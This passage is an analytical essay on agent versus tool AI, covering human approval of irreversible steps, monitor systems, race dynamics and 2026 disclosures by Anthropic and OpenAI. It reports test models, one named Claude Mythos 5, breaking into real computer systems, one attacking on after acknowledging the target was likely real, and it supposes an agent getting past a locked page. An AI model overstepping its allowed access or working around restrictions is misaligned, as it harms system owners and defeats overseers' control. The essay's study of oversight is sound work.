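The writer Gwern Branwen has argued since 2016 that agents will outperform tools and so displace them. One reason is that agents don't have to wait for a person. An agent working alone finishes a job of 1,000 one-second steps in about 17 minutes, but having a person spend 30 seconds approving each step adds more than eight hours. The other reason is that acting makes a system more capable, because it can choose which facts to look up, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more effort. For instance, a model that runs its own code will find errors that a model that only suggests code will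 miss.

The growth of AI agents supports Branwen's argument. Developers began to turn language models into agents well before the models were reliable, and users often let them work without approving each step. But people can supervise an agent without approving every step. If only ten of the 1,000 steps, such as payments, are hard to undo, approving those ten adds five minutes. Drexler similarly argues that people can guide and monitor fast AI research from outside its inner loop.

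Someone still has to know which ten steps matter. An agent that wrongly classifies a deletion as reversible won't ask for permission. Scientist AI could identify the risky steps, but Bengio and colleagues say it would have to be at least as capable as the agent it was checking. Developers who wanted to use one of the world's most advanced agents safely would then need a second system at least as advanced.

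Branwen's argument counts more against tool AI than against narrow AI. A self-driving car is narrow, but it has an agent's speed because it brakes without waiting for human approval. Someone who accepts everything Branwen says about agents could still prefer many narrow agents.

A predictor without goals is also easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could do it:

1. Ask the predictor what a skilled agent would do next to achieve some goal.
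2. Have an ordinary program carry out the answer.
3. Add the result to the question and ask again.

This is very close to how developers turn a language model into an agent. Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of the predictor to block dangerous questions and answers, but they admit that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. Their design would still help somewhat, since the resulting agent should have only the goals its user gave it. But it would also be very good at planning for a user whose goals were bad.

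Competition makes all these restraints harder to keep. In *Keep the Future Human* Aguirre sees four ways for a race between companies or countries to end:

- An agreement or an outside force stops it.
- One side builds AGI first and stops the others.
- The rivals destroy each other's ability to continue.
- Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

He thinks only the first is acceptable, but each side can refuse to slow down because it expects the others to carry on. He answers that nobody would gain by winning the race, because nobody could control what the winner built. He compares this to the end of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that neither could win a nuclear war and agreed to large cuts in their weapons. The comparison helps only if governments share his pessimism, because a government that expects to control its own AGI and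 fears a rival's still has a reason to race.

Karnofsky had considered the same objection in 2012. He replied that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would also ignore any theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security that stopped people from releasing agents. That is a good reply to MIRI, but in making it he concedes that a safe design is not enough. Drexler doubts that the pressure is so strong, at least for strategic decisions. A company can have AI systems prepare a merger in an hour and still let its directors take a week to decide, although a missile defence crew has to decide much faster.

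### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models included Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

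Anthropic later concluded that the models had behaved badly, but only within a narrow scope. They kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. When researchers altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely.

A system can therefore stick to its task and still do harm. A narrow program built only to break into computers would probably have attacked the same targets, and could not have considered whether they were real. Disconnecting the test environment would have prevented the break-ins with either kind of system.

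OpenAI had also disclosed that its models reached real systems during safety testing. Axios wrote that the two companies' disclosures raised new questions about how developers secure their test environments.

Generality would matter more if a system worked around a restriction instead of stopping, because finding a way past an unexpected obstacle takes a wide range of skills. Suppose a company asks a general agent to fill in forms on a website, and one of the pages is locked. The agent might look for another way in, whereas a simple form-filling program would stop.

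The incidents are good evidence that developers can't yet rely on general agents to stop when they might do real harm. They are much weaker evidence of how safe narrow systems are, because nobody gave a narrow system the same work. Anthropic and OpenAI were also running safety tests at the time, whereas hospitals had relied for years on the program that Obermeyer studied before his team published its fault. A fairer test would give a general agent and a form-filling program the same thousand forms, some of them behind locked pages, and count wrong entries and unauthorised actions. The narrow program might well make more wrong entries than the agent but take no unauthorised actions.
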